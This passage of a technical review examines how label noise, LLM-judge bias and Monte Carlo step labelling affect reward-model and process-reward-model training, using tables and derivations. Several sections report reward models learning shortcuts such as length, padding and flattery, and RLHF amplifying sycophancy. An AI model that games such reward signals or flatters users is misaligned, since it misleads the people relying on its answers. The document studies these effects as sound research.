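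The data's source had a similar effect in a study of even rawer data. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut web pages about mathematics in two and trained reward models to prefer the true continuation to continuations from other passages. With 11 million tokens of text, a 3B model's score on RewardBench v2 rose by up to 7.7 points using the cleaner of two web collections and by up to 5.3 using the other. Progress with the second collection was also noisier and stopped earlier. The trained 3B model reached only about 36, compared with 74.7 for the Skywork model of the same size, so this signal is far from replacing curated pairs.

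### What votes add to a smaller dataset

A team with some carefully made preference pairs can train on votes first, then fine-tune on those pairs. Wang and colleagues did this with three public preference datasets. The table shows the models' average accuracy on five sets of questions with a right answer, after correcting for style.

| Fine-tuning data | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
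|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 64.4 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 64.2 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 68.3 | 69.4 | 73.5 | 74.8 |

For the 72B model, the gain from votes shrank from 5.3 points to 1.3 as the fine-tuning set grew. Training on 15 million votes plus 7,000 pairs worked better than training on 100,000 pairs alone, but worse than training on 800,000 pairs alone. The 7B model gained only about a point from votes in each case.

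Agreement with Chatbot Arena votes also improved, by 1.9 points for the 72B model with the smallest fine-tuning set and by 0.8 with the largest. More votes alone had brought no such improvement. Some safety scores rose and others fell. The paper's headline percentages are relative to the starting score, so they look larger than the gains in points. For example, its 14% gain on one coding test is a rise from 60.8 to 69.3.

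### Why did Skywork's unchecked pairs not help?

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they measured different things. Liu and colleagues measured how often a reward model ranks a pair correctly, while Wang and colleagues mostly tracked the loss, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and its scores always differ by 0.5. If training widens every difference to 1.5 without changing any ranking, the loss falls from 0.57 to 0.50. For a model that is right on only 60% of pairs, the same change raises the loss from 0.67 to 0.80.

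Therefore, neither a falling loss nor a rising loss on subjective tests necessarily reflects a change in ranking quality. But stretching can't fully explain the results on subjective tests, because more data didn't help there even in the style analysis, where the fitted weight $\alpha$ cancels out the stretching.

Adding more StackExchange votes also seems to improve accuracy only modestly. Going from 800,000 to 2 million unfiltered pairs raised the 7B model's five-benchmark average from 71.7 to 72.4. This gain is closer to Skywork's nearly flat line than one would expect from the loss curves.

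Model size is the best-tested explanation for the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues' 7B model also failed to improve on several objective tests. Wang and colleagues trained all their models on the same votes, so size must account for the contrast within their study. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) likewise found that a reward model's validation loss fell as a power law in model size when data was plentiful. But neither Skywork nor the *WorldPM* team trained a 70B model on Skywork's unchecked mixture, so it is unknown whether that data would have helped a larger model.

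Who or what labelled the pairs probably matters too. The 12 million pairs that didn't help had machine-made labels, and a labelling model may repeat the same mistake across thousands of pairs. Forum votes come from many different people, whose mistakes are more likely to cancel out. Still, the Reddit and Quora results show that human votes aren't enough on their own. This explanation is also a conjecture, because neither study labelled the same answers with both human votes and a model.

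Liu and colleagues say their result partially agrees with the finding that subjective preferences don't scale. That can be only part of the answer, because they classified about three quarters of their pairs as objective.

### How quickly the returns shrink

Data that keeps helping can still become a poor purchase. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much a given number of comparisons can improve a model's answers. In their simplified setting, answer quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain over an average answer then satisfies

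$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ limits how far optimisation may move the model from its starting point.

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about the quality of any other answer, so even the best possible method can only find the best of these. The expected best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which grows very slowly with $n$.

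To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on those labels. Each one then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and the 70B model scored the picks. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The value of $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by 40% from 600 to 300,000 pairs and would rise by another 14% at 15 million.

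Some verifiers level off completely. *CDRRM* (2026) trained a judge that works from written criteria, and its accuracy stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, even when the training set grew to 20,000. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that benchmark accuracy plateaued for reward models that score image captions and generated images, whatever the researchers changed in training.

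The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured persisted even with noisy labels. In one set of runs, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the 70B model's own ranking, and the same curve still explained about 95% of the variation. However, these errors were random and most likely where two answers were nearly equal. The labelling model was also the final judge, so labels that reflected its biases couldn't be counted as errors.

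Real feedback can contain systematic errors. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot answers, using ratings that a language model inferred from users' next messages. Accuracy generally improved with more data. For the same amount of data, drawing it from ten times as many users gave better results.

However, users often complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a request. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such labels, roughly 0.3% of the dataset. Without that correction, their 4B model preferred a proper refusal in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it. The uncorrected model also chose the helpful answer to a harmless request more often, in 97.0% of cases instead of 72.0%, so the uncorrected labels had biased it against refusing in general.

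## When can more data average out labelling errors?

More data averages out random labelling errors, though this may take a great deal of data. Systematic errors, which push labels in one direction, remain however large the dataset grows. Real labels contain both kinds, so the effect of adding data depends on how large the systematic error is compared with the uncertainty left by the existing data.

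### Random flips weaken the signal

Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $P$, and a careless process then swaps each label with probability $e$, whatever the pair. A label names A as the winner if the judge preferred A and the label survived, or if the judge preferred B and the label flipped:

$$P_{\text{obs}}=(1-e)P+e(1-P)=(1-2e)P+e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives A's lead in the noisy labels:

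$$P_{\text{obs}}-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\left(P-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $e$ is below one half, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the better answer stays ahead. But its lead shrinks. The random error in an observed share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many. For $P=0.8$:

| Flip rate | Observed preference for A | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
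|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 68% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 62% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 56% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The multipliers are accurate for nearly tied answers but somewhat low for a clear preference like this one, because errors push the labels closer to an even split, which makes them vary more. Accounting for this raises the multipliers from 2.8 to 3.8 and from 25 to 38.5.

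The same factor appears in the classic theory of noisy labels, which Dana Angluin and Philip Laird began in 1988. As Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains, a classifier with true error rate $R$ contradicts a share $e+(1-2e)R$ of the noisy labels. The classifier that contradicts the fewest labels in the long run is therefore also the most accurate one. To pick a classifier with error below $\varepsilon$ from a set of $H$ candidates, one of them perfect, it is enough to have

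$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2e)^2}\ln\frac{2H}{\delta}$$

labels, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. Aouad and colleagues proved something similar for reward optimisation: noisy comparisons leave the growth of the achievable gain unchanged and affect only a constant factor.

A team could instead label the same examples several times and take a majority vote on each. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares this with labelling new examples and finds nearly the same bounds on the total number of labels, with voting slightly worse. If the errors are random, there is little reason to prefer relabelling old examples to labelling new ones.

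Even random errors can do damage when a team mixes noisy labels into a clean set and weights them all equally. Take a close comparison with $n$ clean votes, and add $N$ votes with flip rate $e$. The strength of the evidence, meaning the lead divided by its random scatter, is then proportional to

$$\frac{n+(1-2e)N}{\sqrt{n+N}}.$$

The first few noisy votes added raise accuracy only if their error rate $e$ is below 25%. At 40%, the clean votes alone are more accurate until the noisy votes outnumber them by 15 to 1. Giving the noisy votes less weight avoids this loss, but requires knowing which votes are noisy.

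### Errors that lean one way

Suppose an LLM judge that favours length replaces the careless process. It assesses quality as well as the careful judges do, but multiplies the odds of the longer answer by six. In the example above, the better answer had odds of 4 to 1. If it is the longer one, its odds rise to 24 to 1 and the judge picks it 96% of the time. If it is the shorter one, its odds fall to 4 to 6 and the judge picks it 40% of the time. When both cases are equally common, the judge picks the better answer 68% of the time, the same rate that 20% random flips produce.

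When the better answer is short, adding more labels makes the majority vote less accurate. A single label ranks the worse answer first 60% of the time. A majority of 11 independent labels with this bias does so 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so 98% of the time. If 20% of labels were instead flipped at random, a majority of 101 would almost always be right.

So whether more data will help depends more on whether most labels are right within each kind of pair than on the overall error rate. Diochnos also covers noise whose rate varies between examples, and noise in which an adversary chooses which labels to flip within a random share of the data. If one candidate classifier is perfect and the chance of a flip stays below one half for every example, enough data still identifies a good classifier. The judge biased towards longer answers breaks that condition whenever the better answer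 is shorter and only modestly better.

A reward model trained on this judge's labels learns to reward length as well as quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar bias, towards answers that agree with the user, in the limit of unlimited data. Even in that limit, the labellers' average bias determines whether the learned reward favours agreement.

Real judges do have such preferences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the LLM judges favoured longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to add padding, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while trying to keep everything else the same. The models they tested preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time. The five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

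Some of this may come from modest imbalances in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The annotators may have been biased toward structure, or the structured answers may often have been better. In either case, a reward model can learn the structure as a shortcut.

Errors can also be shared between labellers without always pointing in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgements together. This is a hypothesis that they have yet to test, but the statistics behind it are standard. If the errors of $n$ labels have correlation $\rho$, the labels are worth only

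$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 labels are worth about nine, and no number of labels is worth more than ten. The same problem affects repeated labels from one LLM judge, and Monte Carlo step labels when a completer keeps recovering from the same kind of mistake.

### How much bias is too much?

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows when biased data becomes harmful. A researcher wants to estimate a quantity and has 1,000 unbiased measurements, each with a variance of 1. She adds $N$ measurements that have the same variance but are too high by $b$ on average, and takes the plain mean of everything. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias:

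$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{1000+N}+\left(\frac{bN}{1000+N}\right)^2.$$

| Biased measurements added | Error with a bias of 0.1 | Error with a bias of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.00099 | 0.00091 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.00053 |
| 10,000 | 0.0084 | 0.00017 |
| Unlimited | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |

With a bias of 0.1, the first additions help slightly, because they reduce variance more than they add bias. The estimate is best with about 53 additions, and beyond 111 it is worse than the estimate from clean data alone. With a bias of 0.01, every addition helps.

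Whether more data helps depends on the size of the bias relative to the standard error of the clean mean. With 1,000 clean measurements, that standard error is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032. If the bias is less than about 0.7 times the standard error, adding biased data always helps. If the bias is larger than the standard error, adding enough biased data does harm. The same source can therefore help a small project and hurt a large one. With only 50 clean measurements, even a bias of 0.1 would never make an addition harmful.

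*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) splits the error in toxicity ratings into bias and variance when the task is to estimate how a group of people would judge a comment. For women's judgements, one estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five human labels. Individual people's labels varied widely around their group's average, while the model's estimates varied little. If the human labels are unbiased, averaging more of them should eventually be more accurate than using the model, because averaging reduces variance but does not remove the model's bias.

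Researchers can also use a small set of trusted labels to measure the bias and subtract it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that many cheap LLM judgements, corrected this way, can give a more precise estimate than human evaluation alone. That result is about estimating an average score. Correcting a reward model's training data is harder because the bias may differ from one kind of answer to another.

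By the same reasoning, random error alone is unlikely to explain why Skywork's 12 million pairs didn't help. An estimated 41% of the labels in the whole pool are wrong. If those errors were random, the 12 million pairs would carry about as much information as 390,000 clean ones, which should have improved on a seed set of 80,000. Systematic errors could explain the result, as could the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found even with accurate labels.

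### What happens when researchers flip labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) ran an early systematic test in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, which studied scale, label noise and information content in four public preference datasets. They flipped a random share of the labels and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. The researchers describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are flipped, but that is too generous a description of the weakest result. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would leave about 55%, and guessing gives 50%.

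That weakest result came from a 7B model trained on HH-RLHF, where Shen and colleagues suspect the original labels were already noisier. When independent flips are combined, their $1-2e$ factors multiply. If a quarter of a dataset's labels are already wrong at random, flipping another 30% raises the total error rate to 40%, and the number of labels needed rises from 4 times to 25 times what clean data would require.

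As the derivation predicts, the reward models' preference probabilities moved towards one half as the flip rate rose, but most rankings stayed the same. Adding data didn't reliably help. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, scored higher than one trained on 140,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

Changes in accuracy can understate the damage from labelling errors. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF with up to half of the labels swapped. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it disagreed with the version trained on unswapped labels in 11% of test pairs. Some of that disagreement would probably appear between any two training runs. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were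 swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

Part of the shrinking gap, which Wu treats as lost signal, is only the change of scale that the formula predicts, and this does not change which answer ranks first. Changed rankings are the more serious problem, and a best-of-64 test showed their effect. As the swap rate rose, the clean model's scores for the selected answers improved less, and at 50% swaps the answers were no better than random picks. Yet every corrupted model scored its own picks higher as the number of candidates grew, so a team looking only at those scores would have seen steady progress.

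The effect of labelling errors depends as much on which labels are wrong as on how many. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. Swapping the pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. In the noisy runs by Aouad and colleagues, the errors also fell mostly on close pairs, but more data kept helping because the noise only moved those labels closer to random. Wu reversed all of the selected labels, so most labels on the closest pairs were wrong, and more data of that kind would only have reinforced the error.

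*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tests labels that record how much better one answer is than another. Replacing 25%, 50% and 75% of the labels with random ones lowered RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 80.4%, 75.7% and 72.2% respectively. A random label favours the better answer about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels is roughly like flipping 25%. Systematic shifts in the rating scale did little harm, with accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. A bias unrelated to the answers' content can therefore be fairly harmless, probably because the training method learns the boundaries between grades.

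Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) make the most direct comparison of random and systematic label flips in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained a 2.8B model with DPO on HH-RLHF and measured how often the reward implied by the trained model ranked test pairs correctly. Random flips lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.3% at a 10% flip rate and to 57.0% at 40%. Flips that favoured shorter answers lowered it to 51.7% at 10% and 52.0% at 40%. The direction of these results fits the theory, but it is hard to explain why accuracy fell so far when a tenth of the labels were flipped and then fell no further. The exact figures deserve caution until someone repeats the experiment with a separate reward model.

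### Where the theory fits large models poorly

If the flip rates are known, a trainer can correct for them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. When both directions flip at the same rate, it is

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}=\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal L(\text{label as given})-e\,\mathcal L(\text{label reversed})}{1-2e}.$$

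At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the given label minus a third of the loss for the reversed label. The correction removes the distortion on average, but dividing by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the flip rate, amplifies the sampling noise, so extra data is still needed. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the random-flip model to preference pairs. Its theory assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice it tunes the rate by cross-validation.

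Methods designed to withstand noisy labels depend on the errors being as random as the methods assume. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a flipped label varies with the content and with how the two answers relate. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, one such method, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO once length-dependent flips reached 20%.

Large networks can also memorise wrong labels instead of averaging over them. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a simplified network, that training eventually memorises a constant fraction of the wrongly labelled examples by fitting their incidental details. Training on each pair only once, as *WorldPM* did, reduces this risk. The HH-RLHF experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues also suggests that memorisation is often incomplete.

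Randomly swapping labels can even strengthen a systematic bias. In Wu's experiment, swapping 30% of the labels at random raised the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29, although the swaps were unrelated to length. As the labels gave weaker evidence about quality, the model's scores depended more on length, a simple feature that was still easy to learn.

Reward models can also inherit biases from their pretrained base models, and more preference data can reduce these. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Reducing the differences inherited from the two base models took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. Another set of reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method may have preserved more of the base model's behaviour.

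Step labels raise a further difficulty because a labeller's leniency doesn't cancel out as it does in a preference pair. A lenient labeller may miss many bad steps while rarely rejecting a good one. Suppose 40% of wrong steps receive a "correct" label and 5% of correct steps receive a "wrong" one. Under Natarajan and colleagues' formula, a step will then receive mostly "correct" labels once its true chance of being correct exceeds 18%. With more labels from the same source, a PRM would only learn that lenient threshold more precisely.

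## Why are automatically made step labels often wrong?

Monte Carlo labelling measures how likely a completer is to reach the right answer from a given step, whereas a PRM should judge whether the step itself is correct. A wrong step can therefore be labelled correct if the completer repairs the mistake, and a correct step can be labelled wrong if the completer fails to finish the solution. These errors depend on the completer's ability and the problem's difficulty, so they are largely systematic, and labelling more solutions with the same completer repeats them. LLM judges and people assess the step itself, but judges overlook many wrong steps, and people often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong.

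### A promising step can be a wrong one

*Math-Shepherd* defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this definition describes a value model, which predicts future success, and that a PRM trained on such labels learns to do the same.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. A problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides out 3 and 7, then wrongly lists the remaining factor, 481, as prime, when it is 13 times 37. But a completer that continues from this step may correct the mistake and reach the right answer, 3 + 37 = 40, and one such success gives the false step a positive hard label. A PRM that the team trained on Monte Carlo labels scored this step 88.9 out of 100.

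The same PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. Xie and colleagues blame training labels that marked correct steps as wrong because the completer failed later, though one score isn't enough to establish the cause. Such failures should be most common on hard problems. If a completer solves an olympiad problem once in 20 attempts, eight continuations from a correct opening step will usually all fail, and the step will get a negative label.

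Automatic labeling is especially likely to miss wrong steps in solutions that still reach the right answer. Such a solution shows that the answer can be reached after the wrong step, so the completer may well reach it too, and the step is then labeled correct. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 18.8% of the correct-answer solutions to MATH problems and 32.2% of those to problems from OlympiadBench, another competition set.

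Monte Carlo labels also inherit mistakes in the answer key. If the reference answer is wrong, every continuation that solves the problem correctly counts as a failure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had wrong or unphysical reference answers. In *SCAN*, a study of noise in Monte Carlo labels, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that their PRM got worse when they added synthetic maths problems to its training data. They suspect the cause was unsolvable problems and wrong reference answers.

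### More continuations trade one error for the other

If each continuation from a step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ succeeds, and so that the step gets a positive hard label, is

$$P(\text{positive label})=1-(1-p)^N.$$

Take a wrong step that the completer repairs 10% of the time, and a correct step on a hard problem from which it succeeds 5% of the time:

| Continuations | Wrong step gets a positive label | Correct step gets a negative label |
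|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |

Doubling the continuations from 8 to 16 causes more correct steps to be labeled correct, but also more wrong ones. Requiring two successes instead of one has the opposite effect. With eight continuations, the wrong step is then mislabeled 19% of the time and the correct one 94% of the time.

No cut-off can label both steps correctly, because the completer is more likely to reach the right answer from the wrong step. With unlimited sampling, the wrong step's soft label would settle at 0.10 and the correct step's at 0.05. This can easily happen when the steps come from problems of different difficulty. Within one problem, a correct step normally has the better chance, so one repair method compares a step's success rate with the completer's success rate on the whole problem.

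*Math-Shepherd* reports this trade-off on a set of hand-checked steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations, but their accuracy fell as more were added. The paper attributes the decline to wrong steps that received positive labels. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as continuations were added, but PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

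Hard labels also discard the number of successful continuations, which helps show how reliable a positive label is. Suppose that continuations succeed 60% of the time from correct steps and 10% of the time from wrong ones, and that three quarters of all steps are correct. A step with exactly one success in eight continuations is then wrong with probability 94%, while a step with four successes is wrong less than 1% of the time. Both get the same positive label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives a more general result: when the success rate varies from step to step, positive labels that rest on few successes are the least reliable. Correct and wrong steps won't separate this cleanly in real data, since a single success on a very hard problem may well come from a correct step.

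### How often Monte Carlo labels are wrong

Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven models in the Qwen2.5 family with the human labels on a test subset of PRM800K:

| Completer | Accuracy of its labels |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 61.0% |
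| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.1% |

The models specialised in maths did slightly better than the general ones, and size hardly mattered. The accompanying F1 scores imply that between 40% and 60% of the tested steps were correct, so a labeller that marked every step correct would have been right about half the time. The Monte Carlo labels were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than that.

These results are much worse than *Math-Shepherd*'s 86%, but that figure comes from only 160 steps, so it has a margin of error of about five points either way. It was also measured on GSM8K, whose problems are easier, and a lenient labeller looks more accurate when most of the steps in the sample are correct. The lower range is probably the better guide for data from competition problems.

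Ding and colleagues investigated where the labeling errors fall. They ran four completers with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen2.5-Math, on the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Each completer generated eight continuations from each step, and its estimate of the first error was the first step from which no continuation succeeded. The team compared this estimate with the position human experts had marked. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch to measure its success rate on that problem.

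| Where the completer puts the first error | Problems on which this mostly happens |
|---|---|
| Too early, at a correct step | Those it rarely solves |
| Too late, or nowhere although there is one | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: those it usually solves. Llama: spread across all success rates |
| In the right place | Those it usually solves |

Labels that place the first error too early are consistent with a completer that fails even after a correct start. Labels that place it too late occur when the completer recovers from the first mistake and fails only after further mistakes. On problems that a completer usually solved, its misplaced labels tended to be late, and small displacements were more common than large ones. Its "no error" labels were also more likely to be correct on these problems than on ones it solved less often.

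Overall, 56.2% of the labels from Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% of those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were wrong. These appear to be rates per solution, and a solution counts as mislabelled unless its first error is marked at exactly the right step. A much lower error rate per step can therefore produce rates this high. For example, a completer that independently labelled each of seven steps correctly 90% of the time would get all seven right in only 48% of solutions.

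Ding and colleagues conclude that labels are best when the completer's ability matches the problem. A very strong model may recover from any mistake in an easy problem, and a weak one may fail on an olympiad problem wherever it starts. In both cases the label has little to do with whether the step is correct. Weak and strong completers tend to err in opposite directions, so a label is more likely to be right when they agree. *Athena* (2025), a study of PRMs for problems that combine text and images, reports label accuracies of 78.2% and 83.4%, apparently for a weaker and a stronger completer, and 94.1% where the two agreed. The sample was only 50 problems.

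### LLM judges let wrong steps through

LLM judges don't confuse correctness with prospects, but they miss many mistakes. Zhang and colleagues list how often several judges name the exact first error in ProcessBench's flawed solutions, and how often they clear its correct ones:

| Judge | Errors found, GSM8K | Errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions cleared, GSM8K | Correct solutions cleared, Omni-MATH |
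|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% | 36.6% | 96.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 45.2% | 91.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 55.7% | 95.3% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 74.8% | 97.9% | 91.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct matters most here because Zhang and colleagues used it to label training data. It rarely marks a correct solution as wrong, but on olympiad problems it misses or misplaces almost two thirds of the first errors. When the team labelled 860,000 solutions with both this model and Monte Carlo sampling, the two methods gave the same error location for only about 40%. At least one method was wrong on each of the remaining 60% or so, which means that one of them mislabelled at least about 30% of all the solutions.

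This leniency gets worse on harder material. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad problems. Its measure for judges is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, so a judge that approves every step scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4%, but Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored only 56.0%. Its two published scores on this task together imply that it approved about 97% of the correct steps and caught only about 15% of the wrong ones.

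Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick judgements from the open model gpt-oss-20B, and its score barely changed. Letting the model reason for longer raised its F1 score, computed here over single steps, from 59.7 to 70.9. We would expect this if the quick judgements share the same mistakes.

Giving the judge the correct final answer helps it spot wrong answers more than flawed reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models whether 237 solutions to physics questions contained an error. With the reference answer, the models' average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. They got better at flagging solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no evidence that they improved on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. When the team presented each wrong solution's own answer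 as the correct one, the share of these solutions flagged fell by 66 percentage points. The judges were largely comparing answers, so labelling steps this way, like Monte Carlo labelling, can miss flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer.

### Human labels contain errors too

People agree much more often on whether a solution contains a mistake than on where the mistake is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step. Agreement on the step rose to 64.3% when the team allowed a difference of one step. Exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and drops it, caused the most disagreement.

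In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, while two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% expected by chance. This agreement rate alone doesn't show which side was wrong when they disagreed. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed each label.

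Annotators also disagree on grade-school problems. Zheng and colleagues gave their experts reference solutions, yet the first three annotators agreed on only 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions that the benchmark kept, compared with 95.9% of the correct ones. An early study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), also used GSM8K. It dropped about 20% of its human-labelled data because annotators agreed too little or flagged the problem as ambiguous. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

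These figures measure disagreement, and the error rate in a finished dataset may be lower, because careful projects keep checking the labels. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 quality-control problems into each of ten rounds of labelling and removed labellers whose quality had dropped too far. But checking takes a lot of time. The *Hard2Verify* annotations went through three rounds of review and took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

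Some apparent errors are only differences in labelling rules. Yeadon and colleagues told annotators not to count a plausible claim as false just because its proof was incomplete. Pandit and colleagues treated insufficient justification as an error, and also marked every step that followed from an earlier mistake as wrong. Under that rule, the last step of the solution about Maria's eggs is wrong, because it shares out 32 eggs when only 30 are left. A PRM800K labeller would have stopped before reaching that step, and a Monte Carlo labeller would mark it correct because the solution already ends in 6.

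## Does a smaller set of better step labels beat a larger noisy one?

In mathematics, it does. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained PRMs on four sets of step labels, and the smallest set, labelled by people, produced the PRM that located mistakes best. When they filtered a noisy dataset of 3 million samples down to half its size, the score rose by 26 points. It is unclear how much of that gain came from removing bad labels and how much from the large model that helped choose which labels to keep. Outside mathematics, direct comparisons of filtered and unfiltered training data are scarce.

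### Four sets of step labels

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter maths model separately on each set. The table shows the F1 scores they reported in January 2025 on the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
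| LLM judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo, same solutions as the judge | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the judge labels and the Monte Carlo labels on the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on judge labels scored 6.4 points higher on average, but the result depends heavily on problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 13 points higher than the judge-label PRM, and it even beat the one trained on human labels. On Omni-MATH, it scored 16 points lower than the judge-label PRM and accepted only 54% of the correct solutions, compared with 95%. Completers often fail on olympiad problems even from a correct step, so a PRM trained on their results learns to reject correct steps.

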